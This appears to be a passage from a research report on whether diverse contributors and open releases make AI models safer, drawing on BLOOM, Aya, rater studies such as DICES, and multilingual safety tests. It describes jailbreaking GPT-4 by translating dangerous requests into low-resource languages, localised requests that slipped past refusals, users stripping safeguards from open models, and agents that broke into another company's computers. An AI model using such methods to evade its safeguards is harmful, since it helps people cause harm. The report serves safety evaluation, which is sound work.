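Some participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia objected to openness itself. They warned that others could exploit data their communities had made freely available, and they wanted those communities to share in the benefits. This is good evidence that a varied group notices different problems, because people whose languages already dominate the web have less reason to worry about such exploitation.

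Jernite and colleagues designed an international organisation to address this concern, which the project's participants had identified, and others. Under their plan, the people and institutions with rights in a collection of text would help decide how developers could use it. BigScience had not fully set up the organisation when training began, but it partly fixed the problem by asking some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission and by keeping the sources separate so that it could trace each text to its origin.

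Respecting the owners' rights also made BLOOM harder to audit. BigScience could publish only 223 of the 498 parts of ROOTS for direct access, and researchers had to apply for the rest. BLOOM counts as fully open on Solaiman's scale, even though outsiders cannot freely download all of its training data.

Privacy was another weak point. The volunteers judged that just over half of the catalogue's entries contained personal information, though in some cases this was only an author's name. BigScience automatically removed details such as social security numbers, but only from the web crawl, which it considered the riskiest part of the data.

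Participants also wrote a licence that lets anyone use BLOOM free of charge but prohibits 13 kinds of use. They based these restrictions on the ethical charter and the model's known limitations. The restrictions also apply to models made from BLOOM by training it further or by copying its outputs. The aim was to control misuse without closing the model. Such a licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights. BigScience also never became a legal entity, so it would have been harder for the project to take anyone to court.

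### Results from 2022

BLOOM's results are historical, since newer models have long overtaken it. Le Scao and colleagues compared it with models of its time, including GPT-3 and OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size.

On HELM, a broad set of English tests, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, which was two years older, and less accurate than OPT. It was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. BigScience had filtered out spam but not offensive content from the training data. This choice protected minority speech but may partly explain the toxicity.

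BLOOM did better in other languages. It beat OPT at summarising articles in several languages, though this was an easy comparison because OPT was trained mainly on English. For translation, Le Scao and colleagues compared BLOOM with a stronger competitor, the specialised translation model M2M-100. The scores below measure how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

| Language | Text in ROOTS | Into English: BLOOM | Into English: M2M-100 | From English: BLOOM | From English: M2M-100 |
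|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 208 GB | 45.6 | 37.2 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Bengali | 19 GB | 29.9 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Swahili | 0.24 GB | 37.4 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.09 GB | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

BLOOM translated well from Swahili into English despite having little Swahili in its training data, but it was nearly useless in Yoruba. The model was therefore not necessarily usable in every language it listed. BLOOM was also nearly 300 times larger than M2M-100, so its lead over that model took far more computing power.

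Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for bias with pairs of sentences that differed only in the social group they mentioned, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". They asked it which sentence was more likely or realistic. A model with no preference would choose the stereotype half the time, and BLOOM chose it 49.8% of the time in English and 50.6% in French. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of limited bias. But BLOOM scored close to chance on several other tasks that used written instructions, so its even split may reflect a failure to process the question. The test also covered only two of BLOOM's 46 languages, because hardly any suitable material existed for the rest.

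Nobody trained a matching model with a smaller and less varied team, so the effect of BLOOM's contributors is uncertain. The evidence that they made a difference is strongest for language coverage and documentation, since volunteers chose the languages, described the sources and wrote the model's documentation together. The evidence is weak for bias and toxicity, where BLOOM's results were ordinary or the test was poor.

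Volunteers also wrote more than 2,000 instructions for over 170 existing datasets, and BigScience used these instructions to teach models to carry out tasks. One of these models, T0, outperformed models ten times its size that had not been trained this way. The result shows that the volunteers' work was valuable, but not whether a uniform group could have written equally useful instructions.

### Aya and Apertus

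In 2023, the research arm of the company Cohere launched Aya, a project that recruited even more widely for this later stage of training. About 3,000 people from 119 countries took part. *Aya Dataset* (Singh et al., 2024) describes about 204,000 examples of instructions and answers that fluent speakers wrote or edited in 65 languages. The project added a collection of 513 million examples, mostly by applying templates to existing datasets and translating them by machine.

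The first Aya model follows instructions in 101 languages. *Aya Model* (Üstün et al., 2024) reports that it beat BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, on most tasks. The researchers also tested a way to make the model safer in several languages. They gave a model a written safety instruction, collected its refusals of harmful requests, and trained Aya to give similar refusals without the instruction. This reduced harmful answers to hostile prompts by 78% to 89%, as judged by human experts.

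This is the best evidence from these projects of a safety improvement across languages. But a model wrote the refusals, so the result reflects the training method more than the work of the 3,000 contributors. The contributors also did not build the underlying model. Aya started from a model that Google had already trained, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists Cohere's own Command model as the base for later versions.

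Apertus, a fully open model from September 2025, covers far more languages than BLOOM and was built by a different kind of team. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Its training text includes more than 1,000 languages, largely because researchers now have much better collections of web pages. Fluent speakers probably did not check the text in most of these languages, so the number of languages a model covers is a poor measure of how many kinds of people shaped it.

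### Who joins in after release

Publishing a model does not by itself bring in contributors. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) treats access to finished resources and the chance to help build and govern them as separate benefits. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects, including BLOOM and OLMo 2, and found that core teams usually do the initial training, while wider participation comes mostly after release. A developer of a Polish model said training takes "very specialised knowledge and not everyone has it".

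Later contributors mostly adapt the model to a language or task, test it, or make it cheaper to run. Earlier research that Linåker and colleagues cite found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99% of the downloads, and that users soon move on to newer models. Maintainers there tend to improve performance and seldom fix faults. An obscure open model may therefore get little more scrutiny than a closed one.

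Openness can still help in unplanned ways. The OLMo 2 team found a bug in how PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, shuffled numbers, and reported it to its developers. Fixing a shared tool can benefit everyone who uses it, including companies with closed models.

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied people who run open models on their own computers. They analysed discussions up to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum where more than 61,000 people had commented. Members valued privacy, reliability and the freedom to experiment, but many struggled with confusing software and the cost of hardware. At least half of the participants in the sample had commented only once, while a small core wrote much of the discussion.

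Some members also used open models to get round what they saw as censorship. This may spare someone researching a sensitive subject a pointless refusal, but it also lets others remove safeguards that prevent harm. People who join in after release may not share the aims of those who built the model. BigScience could ask its participants to agree on an ethical charter, but it had little control over strangers who downloaded BLOOM.

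### Computing power and the frontier

Computing power limited even BigScience. Training BLOOM took 384 high-end processors about three and a half months, which only a public grant made possible. The grant also set the timetable, because the supercomputer was available only at certain times. Akiki and colleagues would have preferred to settle the rules for handling data before collecting it, but the groups had to do much of this work at the same time. The volunteers had real influence over the languages and sources, but other people set the budget and deadline.

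Most groups cannot get such a grant, so they adapt models that large companies release. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that companies such as Meta and Alibaba open their models for strategic reasons, as part of a contest for technological leadership. Other firms can still learn from these models and build on them. This is an argument about incentives, and Foster does not measure how much others gain. If the argument is right, outsiders can count on having new models to adapt only as long as openness suits the companies.

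BigScience's varied team did not produce a frontier model, but that does not show that variety made BLOOM worse. BigScience divided the model's training among many languages, so a lower score in English was predictable. It also wanted a model that researchers could study, whereas a company has commercial reasons to seek the highest score. BLOOM was too weak to test whether a varied team would make a frontier model safer. It could barely follow instructions, so it could not have broken into another company's computers as OpenAI's agents did.

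A company could adopt much of BigScience's method without releasing a model. It could let fluent speakers choose sources and set filters, and give lawyers and social scientists a say before training starts. It would probably have to pay them, because many of BigScience's contributors volunteered out of belief in the project's goals. Those volunteers could also see the working documents and publish what they learned. Contributors to a fully closed model might give equally good advice, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had followed it.

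## Who judges what is unsafe

Before a developer can train a model to avoid harmful replies, somebody has to decide which replies are harmful. Developers usually ask three to five people, called raters, to judge each example, and record their average or majority view as the right answer. A narrow group of raters may overlook harms that other people would see. Researchers can measure how much it overlooks by giving the same examples to a larger and more varied group.

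### A hundred judgements of each conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, made two collections of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in India and the United States judged the 990 conversations in the first. The second has only 350 conversations but allows closer comparison between groups. For this collection, 123 Americans of different ages, races and ethnicities each judged every conversation. The team then discarded the work of 19 raters who seemed careless, for example because they answered suspiciously fast, which left 104 judgements of each conversation.

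The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and company policy. A rater's verdict counted as unsafe if they answered "yes" to any question. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and the rest were unsure.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters thought it unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

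The full group of raters caught this reply, but a normal-sized panel might not. If a developer picked five of these White raters at random, there would be a 23% chance that most of them had called the reply unsafe. With five of the Black raters, the chance would be 86%.

Recruiting a varied panel does not solve the problem if the developer then takes a majority vote. If 100 people judge two replies and ten of them belong to a minority group, the other 90 can outvote them.

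| | Minority raters who say "unsafe" | Other raters who say "unsafe" | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 20 of 100 | Safe |
| Reply B | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 20 of 100 | Safe |

Everyone in the minority group objects to reply A, whereas the objections to reply B are spread evenly across groups and may be noise. A developer who keeps only the majority label can't tell the two cases apart. Aroyo and colleagues therefore published every rater's verdicts, along with the rater's age group, gender and race or ethnicity.

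### How much a rater's background explains

Most conversations divide people less neatly than the one about lynching. Homan and colleagues analysed both collections together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, and found that neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself once they allowed for raters' other characteristics, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. A company that recruited "Asian women" as a single group would average out these opposite tendencies. Some groups were tiny (only ten raters were Indigenous), so the finer comparisons are rough.

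According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier research found that people's moral values and individual habits of judging predict what they consider unsafe better than their demographic group does. Values are expensive to measure, so demographic categories remain a practical substitute. But a company could hire people from every category who still think alike.

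DICES also contains evidence against the simplest version of the claim. A small group of Google's own trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the varied crowd, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of the conversations (about 105), the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4% (about 14). The experts may have been better at spotting violations of company policy, or they may have been too strict, and nobody has a record of actual harm that would show which. The majority vote may also explain part of the gap, because it discards objections raised by only a minority of the crowd.

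*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers more countries, with feedback on language models from 1,500 English-speaking participants, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. It links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The project steered people towards controversial topics, but it mainly records which replies they liked, and a person can dislike a reply without thinking it dangerous. *PluriHarms* (2026) argues that neither DICES nor PRISM systematically targets cases where people are likely to disagree.

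### What varied raters saw in images

In a later Google study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), researchers selected 1,000 AI-generated images that five raters trained in safety policy had already judged, preferring those on which the five had disagreed. They recruited 637 people from 30 groups, each a combination of age, gender and ethnicity, and collected about 32 judgements of each image and its prompt.

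Black and White raters differed only slightly on average. If one of each scored the same sort of image for how harmful they personally found it, the Black rater had a 57% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure fell to 53% when they rated how harmful other people would find it. So people can partly anticipate objections they don't share, which helps a team that lacks diversity.

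Small average differences between groups can still change whether a particular image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing one panel of five raters from a single group and another panel of five from everybody else. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each typically flagged 24 to 28 that the comparison panel passed. White panels typically missed 17 that non-White panels flagged. These are only about 4% to 6% of the images, but a company that generates millions of images would meet such cases often.

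The policy-trained raters and two automatic safety filters all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, but the diverse raters considered many of those 307 harmful. The gap was much smaller for sexual images. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that current safety checks may miss harms that diverse raters are better at catching.

That is probably right, but the study exaggerates how much the trained raters missed. The researchers favored images that had split the trained raters, so they selected many that a narrow majority had passed. They also took the higher of each varied rater's two harm scores, which made that group look more sensitive. They did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the difference came from background or training.

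Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a small language model could imitate different groups, which might save developers money compared with asking people. Telling the model which group to imitate raised the correlation between its scores and that group's scores from about 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This was too weak for the model to replace asking people, though a larger model might do better.

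### Safeguards in other languages

Language is a clearer test than taste or offence, because most people agree that a model should refuse to help with a serious crime in any language. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of a set of dangerous requests in English, but to nearly half of them in Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which are low-resource languages, meaning that little text in them is available for training. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, combines several such languages, so it overstates the risk in any single one. The rate stayed below 15% in languages with more training data.

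The weakness also affected people who were not trying to defeat the safeguards. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that even for these users, models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

This gap has mostly closed in newer models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated Deng's test on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or 2026. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Lee and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant, which is surprising for 81,900 responses, but the difference is small either way.

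Individual models differed widely from the average. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 percentage points less safe in them, and the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points less safe. The paper states that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but its results show a 2.8-point difference for Gemini 3 Pro.

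Some models now reverse the old pattern and are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations (models with different settings for how randomly they choose words) in ten languages. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including every configuration of DeepSeek and xAI's Grok, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. A model might seem safe in Bengali because it did not understand the question, but Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, too few to explain the result.

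Other recent tests still find weaker protection outside English:

- Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a joint test by government AI institutes of two open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, but the share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English result.
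- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English from Llama 3.1 8B, and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages. Software did both the translating and the judging.
- *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the literature, cites a 2026 study of 12 Indian languages in which safety declined steadily as the amount of training data fell.

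These results are compatible because the remaining gaps are largest in small, older or open-weight models. None of the tests covers the models that leading companies released in the second half of 2026 or those they have kept internal.

The history gives some support to both sides. Outsiders were able to expose GPT-4's weakness because OpenAI sold access to the model. But companies then reduced the gap without publishing their models' weights. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* attributes the general improvement to two more years of multilingual safety training, which is plausible, although the companies have not disclosed who contributed to that training. This kind of repair may not require a varied workforce, since Aya's developers greatly reduced harmful answers in several languages by training it on refusals that another model had written.

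Speakers of a language are harder to replace as testers when the danger depends on local knowledge. Lee and colleagues had native Korean speakers adapt American test questions to Korean people, places and institutions. Llama 4 Maverick refused to help with smuggling from Mexico to the United States but answered a matching request about smuggling from China to Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 refused a request involving the Somali militant group al-Shabaab but treated a matching one about a Korean criminal network as fiction. A tester who only translated the American questions would have missed both faults. These are selected examples, though. Overall, the models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English.

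Native speakers also helped Zhang and colleagues identify badly mistranslated questions that had distorted some of the results. In the joint government test, human judges found answers in Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and other languages that opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues conclude that an AI judge is a promising first check, but that people still have to review subtle cases.

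### Recruiting varied people without opening the model

Defenders of closed models can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that a company can hire varied raters, translators and testers while keeping its model private. DICES supports this argument. Its conversations came from work on LaMDA, a chatbot that the public could not use when Google described it in early 2022. Its raters were paid contractors who needed to see the chatbot's replies but not its weights or training data.

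A company can also invite the public to help write a model's rules. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise and compare its draft answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. The researchers selected statements with broad support, removed duplicates, and rewrote the rest in the form that training required. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

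Anthropic then trained one research model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social characteristics, including age, disability and religion. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless.

It is less certain that the variety of the participants was responsible, because nobody trained a third model on rules that a small, uniform group had written with the same emphasis on objectivity. *C3AI* (2025) also points out that researchers had not yet established how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. And a multiple-choice bias test does not show that fewer people came to harm.

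*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a promising step towards more democratic control of AI, but warns that the process is a form of majority rule. Huang and colleagues partly guarded against this by favouring statements supported by groups with different opinions. That makes it harder for a majority to impose a rule that a minority rejects, but it doesn't help a minority that needs a rule nobody else cares about, like the ten raters who object to reply A.

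The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to use, and when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research.

OpenAI has since asked for public views on its Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, it said that a pilot with around 1,000 people had informed some changes, though the group was not yet broadly representative. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a second round that August with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

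Each participant read between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its preferences matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the written rules, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data.

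OpenAI's researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some for the next version, postponed some and rejected others. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

In one conversation, a researcher who read the participants' comments inferred that they would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated system missed this. Here the consultation revealed a possible safety improvement, but OpenAI did not measure whether any of the changes it adopted made its models safer.

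A company also should not simply do whatever most participants prefer. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether more permissive rules might allow mass manipulation, a danger that someone ranking one answer at a time would have little reason to think about. This is a fair reason for the company to keep the final decision, but outsiders then have to trust how it weighs such risks against its own interests.

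### Consultation without the power to check

Recruiting varied people to judge a fully closed model means they are consulted, but it doesn't let them check, contest or change the result. Suppose that one of the Black raters in DICES had judged the lynching reply for such a model. To check the result, she would need to see which label the company recorded, or put similar questions to the next version of the model. To contest it, she would need someone obliged to answer her complaint. To change it, she or people like her would need a say in the rules or the release.

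The evidence links consultation to safety mainly through finding faults. Varied raters noticed possible bias that trained raters and filters had let through, and Korean speakers found gaps that took Korean knowledge to spot. Collective Constitutional AI goes further, because the model trained on the public's rules did better on a bias test. A closed developer could get all these benefits, provided it keeps minority judgements instead of averaging them away, and acts on them.

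A different kind of evidence supports auditability. Outsiders found the weakness in GPT-4's safeguards, and other outsiders later tested which companies' models had improved. Both groups needed access to the models, but not to their weights. Nobody outside the developer can repeat such a test on a fully closed model, even if its raters speak many languages.

Publishing the judgements allows a weaker sort of check. Google released the individual verdicts in DICES, so other researchers can re-examine them. OpenAI published its participants' responses, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released a further dataset in which people wrote out the criteria behind their preferences. Outsiders can use it to see why people preferred one answer to another, but not how OpenAI weighed those reasons in its internal review.

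Even official bodies may be consulted but have little power to check for themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records what each government institute did in their joint tests. In the ten-language test, Singapore's institute led the work and ran the models in every language. Australia and Japan also ran their own tests in one language each, while the other institutes mainly translated or validated the questions and judged the answers. Because both models were open-weight, any institute with enough computing power could have repeated the test later.

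There is hardly any evidence on whether letting people contest or change a model makes it safer. BigScience gave speakers of many languages real influence over BLOOM's training data, but its bias test was too weak to show an effect. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave participants a right of appeal or a vote on the final rules, so their projects cannot show what such rights would achieve. A company could test this by letting one group of raters challenge its labels, denying another group that right, and comparing how many faults it fixed with each group.

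All these studies concern what a model writes to a user. A varied panel may notice a slur or a dangerous answer in Swahili, but none of the studies asked raters to spot an agent tampering with its records or breaking into another company's computers. Those are the more immediate dangers of a model with no public users, and noticing them probably depends more on technical skill and access to transcripts than on a rater's age, race or first language.

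## Many contributors in open-source software

People who want AI models opened often borrow the argument that open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, becomes safer as more people look at it. Software is a good place to test this because version histories show who changed each file and public databases list security flaws found later, whereas no comparable records link BLOOM's contributors to its faults.

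### What Raymond claimed

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form after watching Linus Torvalds build the operating system Linux with volunteers around the world: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond named this Linus's Law. He stated it more carefully in *Release Early, Release Often*, writing that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds added that these are often different people, and that finding the problem is harder.

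The reasoning depends on the variety of contributors as well as their number. Each new user runs the program in a slightly different way, and each co-developer has different tools and habits, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another.

Extra people can also get in each other's way. If everybody on a team of N people has to talk to everybody else, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from 10 people to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects, warned for this reason that adding people to a late project makes it later. Raymond (2002), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, replies that open projects mostly avoid this problem because typically one to three core developers handle the contributions while hundreds of other people work separately. Raymond also thinks that access to the code makes those people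 more useful, since they may be able to point to the faulty line instead of only reporting symptoms.

Raymond's main evidence was that Linux worked well even though many people had changed it. This shows that having many contributors need not ruin a program, but not that a smaller team would have done worse. The claim also concerns bugs in general. People run into ordinary bugs by using a program, but a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) may cause no trouble until someone attacks. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and found that the files with the highest density of bugs were not the ones with the highest density of vulnerabilities.

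### The Linux study

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, tested Raymond's claim on the kernel, or core, of a commercial version of Linux. They counted how many developers had changed each file and checked which files turned out to have vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

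Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), gives the details using somewhat later data, which cover 16 months of work by 557 developers on 10,454 files. In 284 of these files, someone found and repaired a vulnerability after the release. About 44% of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with under 3% of the rest. But the figures imply that only about 60 files had that many developers, and that these made up less than a tenth of the vulnerable files.

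The correlation does not show that extra developers cause faults. The vulnerable files had 2.3 times as many developers as the others on average, but 3.6 times as many changes, and every change is a chance to make a mistake. A file that handles data from the internet, for example, may need frequent changes, which bring in more developers, and it is also exposed to attack. Such a file would have many developers and many vulnerabilities even if neither caused the other. Developers might also work on a file because it is badly written and needs fixing.

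The study was also limited to vulnerabilities that had already been found. If busy files get more scrutiny, more of their flaws will be found. That is what Raymond predicted, but the study would count it as evidence against his claim. The study also counted only the people who changed a file, not those who read or tested it.

Meneely and Williams say that another of the study's findings supports Raymond. Files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were more likely to be vulnerable, perhaps because the groups did not share what they knew. The same result could also support Brooks, as an example of poor coordination.

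In a 2010 replication, Meneely and Williams added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as files changed by fewer developers. The pattern is therefore not limited to Linux, but the replication has the same difficulties establishing cause and effect.

### Reviewers, newcomers and repairs

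A later study of Chromium came closer to measuring how many people inspected the code. Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews, in which developers examine a colleague's change, and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files whose reviewers had experience of reviewing security fixes were less likely to be vulnerable. A team may assign more reviewers to risky files, so the first result does not show that extra reviewers make code less secure. The second suggests that reviewers' relevant experience matters more than their number, much as LAION needed someone who knew about child safety.

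Newcomers seem to carry some risk. Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the changes that introduced them, and found that changes by developers new to the code were twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability. In a proprietary Cisco product, Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011) found that a larger team and steady growth preceded periods of better quality, while growth that kept accelerating preceded worse quality. They measured failures in general, not security, but their result suggests that a project can take on many contributors without losing quality if they join gradually.

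*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), the largest of these studies, examined about 146,000 packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. For 22,000 of them, it could measure how long a package kept using a vulnerable component after a corrected version was available. Larger, newer projects with more contributors switched sooner. These projects also had more downloads, so pressure from users may explain some of the difference.

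The researchers' software could also have checked whether a project's contributors came from at least two organisations, a simple measure of contributor diversity, but they left this check out because it took too much computing power. None of these studies tests whether a varied group finds more vulnerabilities than an equally large and skilled group of similar people.

### Open and proprietary programs

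*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open-source and nine proprietary products, using vulnerabilities published up to January 2009. The table shows the average number of days between published vulnerabilities for four pairs of products. A higher number means that vulnerabilities were published less often.

| Type of program | Open-source | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2: 5 days | Internet Explorer 7: 13 days |
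| Email | Thunderbird 1: 14 days | Outlook Express 6: 121 days |
| Web server | Apache 2: 41 days | Internet Information Services 5: 41 days |
| Office software | OpenOffice 2: 63 days | Microsoft Office 2003: 19 days |

Schryen warns against ranking the products' security by these numbers, because people search more for vulnerabilities in popular or large programs and some vulnerabilities are much worse than others. The study found no significant difference between open and proprietary software in how vulnerabilities came to light or how vendors repaired them. It also found no observable difference between open projects that accepted code from any volunteer and those that a small group tightly controlled. With only 17 products, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but a large and general advantage for openness should have been visible.

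### Whether anybody was reading

Publishing code does not guarantee that people will read it. Few outsiders contributed to the encryption software OpenSSL before its serious Heartbleed flaw came to light in 2014. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), the code was hard to understand, the project had no guidelines for contributors, and nearly 1,500 reported issues were still open. *Underproduction* (2021) describes a wider problem in which some heavily used programs get much less volunteer work than they need.

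Language models are now finding vulnerabilities that human readers missed. Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) argues that the models find them wherever they look. People may have looked before and failed to notice them, so the article's conclusion that nobody was looking is too strong. The models are good at this work, though. Aas (2026), who writes about software security, thinks they have been essential since early 2026 and doubts that human researchers would do more to reduce the vulnerabilities in a program.

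AI code reviewers do not necessarily add variety. Bonifield (2026), in *Linus Torvalds says Linux security list is becoming ‘unmanageable’*, reports Torvalds's complaint that people keep finding the "same things with the same tools" and send reports without fixes. A thousand people who run the same model on the same code may find little more than one person would, and someone still has to fix what they find. A company can also run such a model on its private code, so proprietary software no longer needs outside volunteers to be heavily scrutinized.

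### The XZ backdoor

In early 2024, a contributor whose identity is unknown used a position of trust to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a file-compression package that many Linux systems use. The backdoor tampered with the program that handles remote logins and probably would have let an attacker into affected computers. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two compromised versions to late February and March 9. The contributor evidently had considerable authority, since Liguori (2024) concluded that they held the key the project used to certify its releases.

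Andres Freund, a developer of the database program PostgreSQL (Xygeni, *XZ Backdoor Attack*), noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. A login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ and published the discovery on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he stressed that he was not a security researcher.

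The case counts against openness because a stranger gained the power to publish malicious code under a trusted project's name. A company usually knows who its employees are, although that does not stop a dishonest one. Reading only the public code also would not have revealed anything obviously wrong, because most of the backdoor was disguised as test files and the part that activated it appeared only in the packages prepared for release.

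But openness also let Freund trace the symptom to its cause without anyone's permission. He could compare the release packages with the public code and see which account had made the changes. Another developer isolated the malicious part, and a third wrote a script to detect vulnerable systems, much as Torvalds had described. Freund reported the problem to Debian and other Linux distributors rather than to the XZ project, which itself seemed to be involved. The user of a proprietary program would normally report a strange delay to its maker, and in a case like this the report might have reached the attacker.

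Freund probably prevented a good deal of harm by exposing the backdoor before most Linux distributions had adopted the compromised versions outside their test releases. A better-made backdoor might not have slowed the logins, so he was also lucky, and nobody knows how many other backdoors have gone unnoticed.

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, 2025) found that 49% of vulnerability reports for npm, an open registry of code libraries, concerned deliberately malicious packages. Most of these were presumably not the work of trusted contributors to established projects, so the figure is better evidence of the risk of letting anyone publish than of the risk of having many contributors.

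### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of this applies to AI models. A person who queries a model through an API is much like Raymond's user without the source code. The researchers who got dangerous answers from GPT-4 in Zulu could demonstrate the symptom but not identify its cause. AI projects also have OpenSSL's problem, since most open models attract few users and presumably few people who examine them.

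The comparison with open-source software breaks down because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can often read a line of code and see what it does. Auditors can look for patterns in the model's activations instead, but in Goyal and colleagues' experiment this worked much less well on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Training data and training code are easier to read than weights, which favours fully open models over those that are only open-weight.

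Even then, readers might miss a backdoor, as the XZ case shows. Part of that backdoor was only in the release packages, not in the public files. Replaying a training run like OPEN-1B's could reveal a similar mismatch in a model. The rest of the backdoor was in the public files, disguised as something harmless, and somebody could disguise harmful documents in published training data in the same way.

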